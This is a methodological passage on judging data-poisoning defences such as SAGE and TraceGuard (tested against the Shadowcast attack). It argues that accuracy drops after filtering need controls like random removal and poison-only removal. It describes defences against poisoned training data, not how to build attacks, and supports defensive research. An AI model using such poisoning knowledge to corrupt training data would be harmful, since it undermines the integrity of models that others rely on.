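Accuracy after retraining also needs the right comparison. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a network's accuracy was 94.9% without a defence and 89.9% after SAGE had removed about 900 of 50,000 images. Losing data can't explain most of that drop, because another filter removed only about 225 images and accuracy still fell to 90.1%, while a third removed over 20,000 and it fell to 87.9%. A difference in how the networks were trained seems more likely. Removing the same number of images at random and retraining in the same way would have helped to identify the cause.

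For poisoned datasets, testers also need a model trained after removing exactly the poison. In a test of TraceGuard on the Shadowcast attack, filtering reduced clean accuracy from 90.2% to 72.0%. When Li and colleagues removed all the poison and kept every clean example, accuracy was 69.5%. When they left the poison in and removed as many clean examples, chosen at random, as TraceGuard had, accuracy was 93.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that accuracy fell because the poison was gone, not because TraceGuard had removed too much clean data.
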